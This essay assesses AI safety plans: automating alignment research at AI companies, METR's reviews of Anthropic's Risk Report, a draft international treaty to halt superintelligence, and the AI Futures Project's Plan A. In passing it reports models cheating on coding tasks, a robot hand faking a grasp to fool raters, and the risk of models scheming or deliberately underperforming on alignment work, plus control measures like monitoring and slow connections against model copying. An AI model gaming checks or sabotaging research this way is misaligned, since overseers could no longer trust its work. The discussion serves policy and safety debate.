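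Yudkowsky and Soares think the process can't start. In a passage the post quotes, they argue that an AI of human ability could not solve alignment, and that nobody could trust one cleverer than human geniuses until alignment was solved. The post replies that a year-long research project doesn't require an AI that clever, and that an AI trained to follow instructions on such projects may well follow them on the next one. It concedes that the AI might instead learn to scheme, and that this could go either way. That is enough to rebut the certainty in the book's title, but a company that plans to rely on the process needs better odds.

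A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that it is hard to check whether AI has done alignment research well. Claude models still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where automatic tests can catch some of the cheating. The commenter also cites a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings, which learned to look as though it was holding a ball because that was easier than grasping it and the raters couldn't tell the difference. Ratings of alignment research could likewise teach an AI system to produce work that only looks sound. The reply was that people won't have to check the work of much later generations of AI, because slightly weaker AI will do it. But if people misjudge the first generation, its successors will inherit the mistake they are supposed to find.

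### The plans in 2026

OpenAI had this plan before Anthropic. In 2023 it set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but disbanded the team the following year. In September 2026, according to Latent Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern for AI research in general could help with alignment, but it could just as easily help OpenAI build stronger models sooner.

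Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives a much fuller argument than Bowman's checklist did, though for the narrower claim that its existing models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic argues that these models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage. It separately assesses the danger that a model might deliberately underperform by small amounts across many pieces of work, which is how a misaligned model doing alignment research could spoil it. It considers catastrophic harm from this likely to be mitigated. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

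In October METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

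This finding complicates the plan to automate alignment research. If the models are safe because they can't do very much, the same limits keep them from doing that research. Once they are capable enough to do it, the main reason for thinking them safe will be gone, and Anthropic will have to rely on its safeguards and alignment training, which METR had less confidence in.

That point may be close. In June, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it choose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe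 from them was low. Readers can't judge most of the evidence themselves, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, has graded the companies' preparations more harshly. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, none of the eight companies assessed got above a D for existential safety. The grades show that the judges were unconvinced, but not where a plan fails.

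The middle step in these plans is no longer blank, which fixes only one of the three faults that the gnomes' chart can stand for. The plans specify who will do the research, and researchers can already test some of the ways of checking it. This makes them much more developed than Sam Altman's 2019 idea of asking a future AI how to make money. But where no experiment can settle whether the research is right, the most important part of the middle step still only restates the goal, which is to "make sure the alignment research is correct". Bowman wants people to be confident in their assessment of the AI's work, but nobody has described a method of checking that would give them that confidence.

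It is also doubtful that the companies' first step, building ever more capable models, makes the middle step more likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that it does. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which a company at the frontier can show that responsible development is possible and so raise the standard for the whole industry. He lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for state AI laws. These measures are evidence that the company will make sacrifices, but none of them provides a way to check AI-written alignment research. Anthropic's models also add to the competition that leaves less time to find one. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problems, but that things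 look grim for everyone if they can't.

Under Bowman's plan, Anthropic would pause if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough, even if that hurt the business. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, points out that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may still stop if nobody can check the AI's research, but it no longer promises to do so while its competitors continue.

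## Pause proposals and what happens after the pause

If no AI company will stop while its competitors continue, one remedy is to make them all stop together. Supporters of a pause want governments to halt or limit the development of more capable AI through an enforced international agreement. Their proposals can lack a middle step in two places. They may not explain how a campaign would lead to an agreement that governments enforce, or what would happen during the pause to bring about a safe outcome. Critics have seldom used the gnomes joke against a pause, but several make the same complaint.

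### From a campaign to an enforced agreement

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Two months later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

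The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Under the draft, governments would ban new AI training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025. People could keep using existing models.

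To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The book proposes a stricter threshold of eight chips. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. Governments would start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, and would have two years to find the smallest clusters.

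A country that broke the rules would normally face sanctions first. If those failed, other members could sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They could do the same to a country that had never signed or had withdrawn. The draft forbids members from using such attacks as a pretext for regime change.

The draft gives governments that want a halt a definite way to enforce one. Its weakest point may be the inspection of suspected secret sites, which needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would have to rely on its spies and on the threat of acting alone, which the draft allows when there is credible evidence of a violation. That threat is easier to believe against a small country than between two nuclear powers.

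Hidden computing is a problem even without a veto. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 10,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They reply that frontier training needs thousands of chips, a large power supply and many staff, any of whom might talk.

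Algorithmic progress would weaken the limits even if nobody cheated. Better methods have cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could do in a week what used to take them two years. The draft therefore also bans research that makes AI more capable or trainable with fewer operations, and officials would interview researchers to check that they were complying. The draft describes restricting research as undesirable but necessary, and acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without anyone noticing.

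The draft also lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues considered this acceptable only while no model could substantially automate AI research. METR's review of Anthropic's early warning threshold suggests that models that can do so may now exist. If they do, a treaty would have to control how people use them as well as how developers train new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures.

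None of these measures can start until governments want them. The authors wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would act, and they sketch a gradual route. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, then make confidential disclosures about their AI systems, and then negotiate limits. But leaders would have to grow more worried at each stage, and the authors don't explain what would worry them. Having a text ready is sensible, but it leaves the first middle step, getting governments to want a halt, to campaigners or events.

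Ben Landau-Taylor argues in "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers" (*Palladium*, January 2025) that the campaigners have made matters worse. He says they inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading AI companies by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful, and that they are now persuading governments of the same thing. If he is right, the campaign makes its own middle step less likely.

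OpenAI's history partly supports him. In February 2015 Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he co-founded OpenAI. Elon Musk, another co-founder, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would go on without him. But nobody knows how quickly AI would have advanced without the warnings, since Google already owned the AI company DeepMind and had commercial reasons to continue. The effect of a warning also depends on which part of it governments believe. Officials who believe only that superintelligence would be immensely powerful may want to have it first, but they would have no reason to if they also expected it to kill its makers.

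### Modest and drastic measures

Supporters of drastic action argue that milder policies are the ones that lack a mechanism. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. If any superintelligence built with current methods would be fatal, these measures only postpone the disaster. A commenter on a forum post by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, makes a similar objection to letting research continue while the public watches the companies and applies pressure, writing that this "is not much of a plan".

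The blogger Scott Alexander suggests a similar test in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, weaker safety rules or a job retraining programme, Alexander suggests asking where the politician thinks it will all end up.

The counter-argument is that partial measures still lower the risk. Scher and colleagues concede that even a five-year pause might reduce it substantially. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so each extra year raises the chance that researchers solve it in time. Some small measures also make larger ones possible. A government that starts registering AI chips now could enforce a treaty later, because unregistered chips will be harder to find.

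Both sides can be right about different measures. A six-month delay is worth little if researchers carry on as before, and more if they use it to finish a safety test that would otherwise have come too late. Supporters of either a modest measure or a long halt should therefore be able to say what it would allow somebody to do.

### What the time is for

The draft treaty's authors divide the route to safe superintelligence into six stages, and the agreement is the fourth. In the fifth, the world works on "solving the problems required to permit the safe development of superintelligence", such as alignment, misuse and concentration of power. In the sixth, it applies the solutions. The fifth stage only restates the goal. The authors are more specific about when governments might lift the restrictions. Possible conditions include a record of alignment researchers solving problems over several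 years and an established consensus that their methods work. These conditions would help governments recognise success, but they aren't a method for achieving it.

Yudkowsky thinks enhanced humans should solve alignment, and he would make raising the intelligence of adults the first priority after a halt. Supporters of this idea have to explain what the enhanced people would do. The question came up under the AI Futures Project's post, where Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, debated enhancement with a commenter who favours it. The commenter suggested that engineers might copy the minds of some wise people into computers and run them at high speed, but mostly wanted to leave such questions to "smarter and wiser future people".

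Kokotajlo doubted that cleverer people would be more careful, since many of those racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent. He also thought it would take at least forty years to raise the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. A small group of enhanced researchers might come sooner. One participant, who is starting an organisation to study adult enhancement, had been hopeful about editing the genes of living adults, but now thinks it would need big breakthroughs. This participant thought altering embryos was quite likely to work within a couple of decades, but the children would then have to grow up.

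AI companies plan to automate alignment research, which leaves the same gap as human enhancement. Proponents of both plans say who will find the missing step, but not what it is. Everyone else would have to trust whoever does the research. An AI researcher may have hidden goals that all its copies share, while enhanced humans would have more familiar motives and would have to live with the result, although some of them might still join the race.

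Enhancement also takes longer, so it needs a more durable agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, but its chance of lasting forty is only 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. If the yearly chance of collapse is 2 percent, those chances rise to about 82 and 45 percent. Supporters of enhancement therefore have to show that the agreement would last long enough, as well as that the biology would work.

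Another reply is that a pause needs no solution in hand if its goal is to avoid catastrophe in the meantime. A city can close an unsafe bridge before any engineer knows how to repair it. On this view, the agreement is itself the middle step, and the only question is whether governments can enforce it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post went further and valued any delay because it gives humanity time "to come up with some miracle", though the commenter could not guess what the miracle would be. An unexplained miracle is also step two on the blackboard in Sidney Harris's cartoon, but hoping for one is a fair reason to wait for someone who, like this commenter, puts the chance of disaster at 98 percent if the companies carry on.

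Another participant expected the world to improve by itself. If the great powers of 2126 are as friendly as France and Germany are now, they will be better placed to restart AI development. This reply also meets one of the conditions for a reasonable blank, because governments could end a pause that did too much harm, whereas nobody could recall a superintelligence. But waiting has drawbacks too, including the medical advances people would go without. Alexander adds that a longer delay leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped to prevent.

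### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a proposal that tries to fill in both middle steps. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The proposal is a theory of victory told as a year-by-year story of how the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander wrote some of the text but is not a co-author.

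In the story, a series of alarming AI systems convinces the American government in the late 2020s that it is losing control. It can't slow down alone without letting China overtake it, so it proposes a joint system of regulation. China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. By the story's estimate, this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

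From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the middle of the decade they stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant humans, and set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The systems may not be trustworthy, so the plan relies on *control*, which means preventing them from doing harm even if they try to. They run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy, and superintelligence comes after this handover.

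Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons for not going more slowly. First, agreements decay. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Second, a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might use them to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, after somewhat more than a decade. Third, technical progress would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too common to monitor. Household devices are not yet a serious loophole, because training one frontier model in secret would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

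The story's politics are its least supported part. In it, America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they realistically would. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't just assume the political change that the policy depends on. He doesn't mention the gnomes, but his objection is that the first middle step is missing. He adds that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead or who sets the limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that the American government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. His example shows that governments can change course suddenly, but it doesn't show that they will choose the course in the story.

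The plan covers China's motives in more detail, though one commenter pointed out that what is good for China may not be good for its leaders. Sharing the benefits of AI could make ordinary citizens rich and weaken the leaders who have to sign the agreement. Another commenter replied that those leaders would face much more danger if America reached superintelligence first. This reply works only if the leaders expect to lose the race and believe that superintelligence is near.

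Even willing governments would have to decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half of a deal, because it describes in detail how the two countries would monitor computing but has no procedure for making decisions. A sceptical commenter on the AI Futures Project's post imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method. In this scenario, the American regulator, with 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, takes weeks to raise the matter, and by then European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make models more inclined to scheme, but the president has other crises. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half in this way.

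The same commenter would rather destroy the factories that make advanced chips, along with many of the chips. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need ten to twenty years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate again. Under Plan A, by contrast, computing power keeps growing while the agreement holds. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use the extra chips to build stronger AI if the rules failed. The proposed safeguard is that each country would be able to destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo accepts that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but points out that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain a larger advantage if few others had any.

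People who don't expect superintelligence soon object that the plan would impose heavy burdens to prevent something that isn't coming. Mowshowitz thinks they are wrong but agrees that anyone who holds this view should oppose the plan. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would stop the officials who set the ceiling from creating artificial scarcity for profit.

The second middle step is again automated alignment research, but with more time and no race. Researchers would still have to find out whether the AI systems' answers were right. In the plan's best case, the systems invent a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove is aligned, or at least accepts correction. A proof would be easier to check than today's experiments, if people could first state correctly what they wanted to prove.

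Soares expects the work to go wrong at this point. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but thinks that humans working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He sees some hope that the attempt would produce enough evidence to convince world leaders to shut development down completely. The authors list a shutdown, Plan S, among their alternatives, and Kokotajlo says it might be better than Plan A. They don't recommend it because they think it would be hard to build support for it and it would be unlikely to last.
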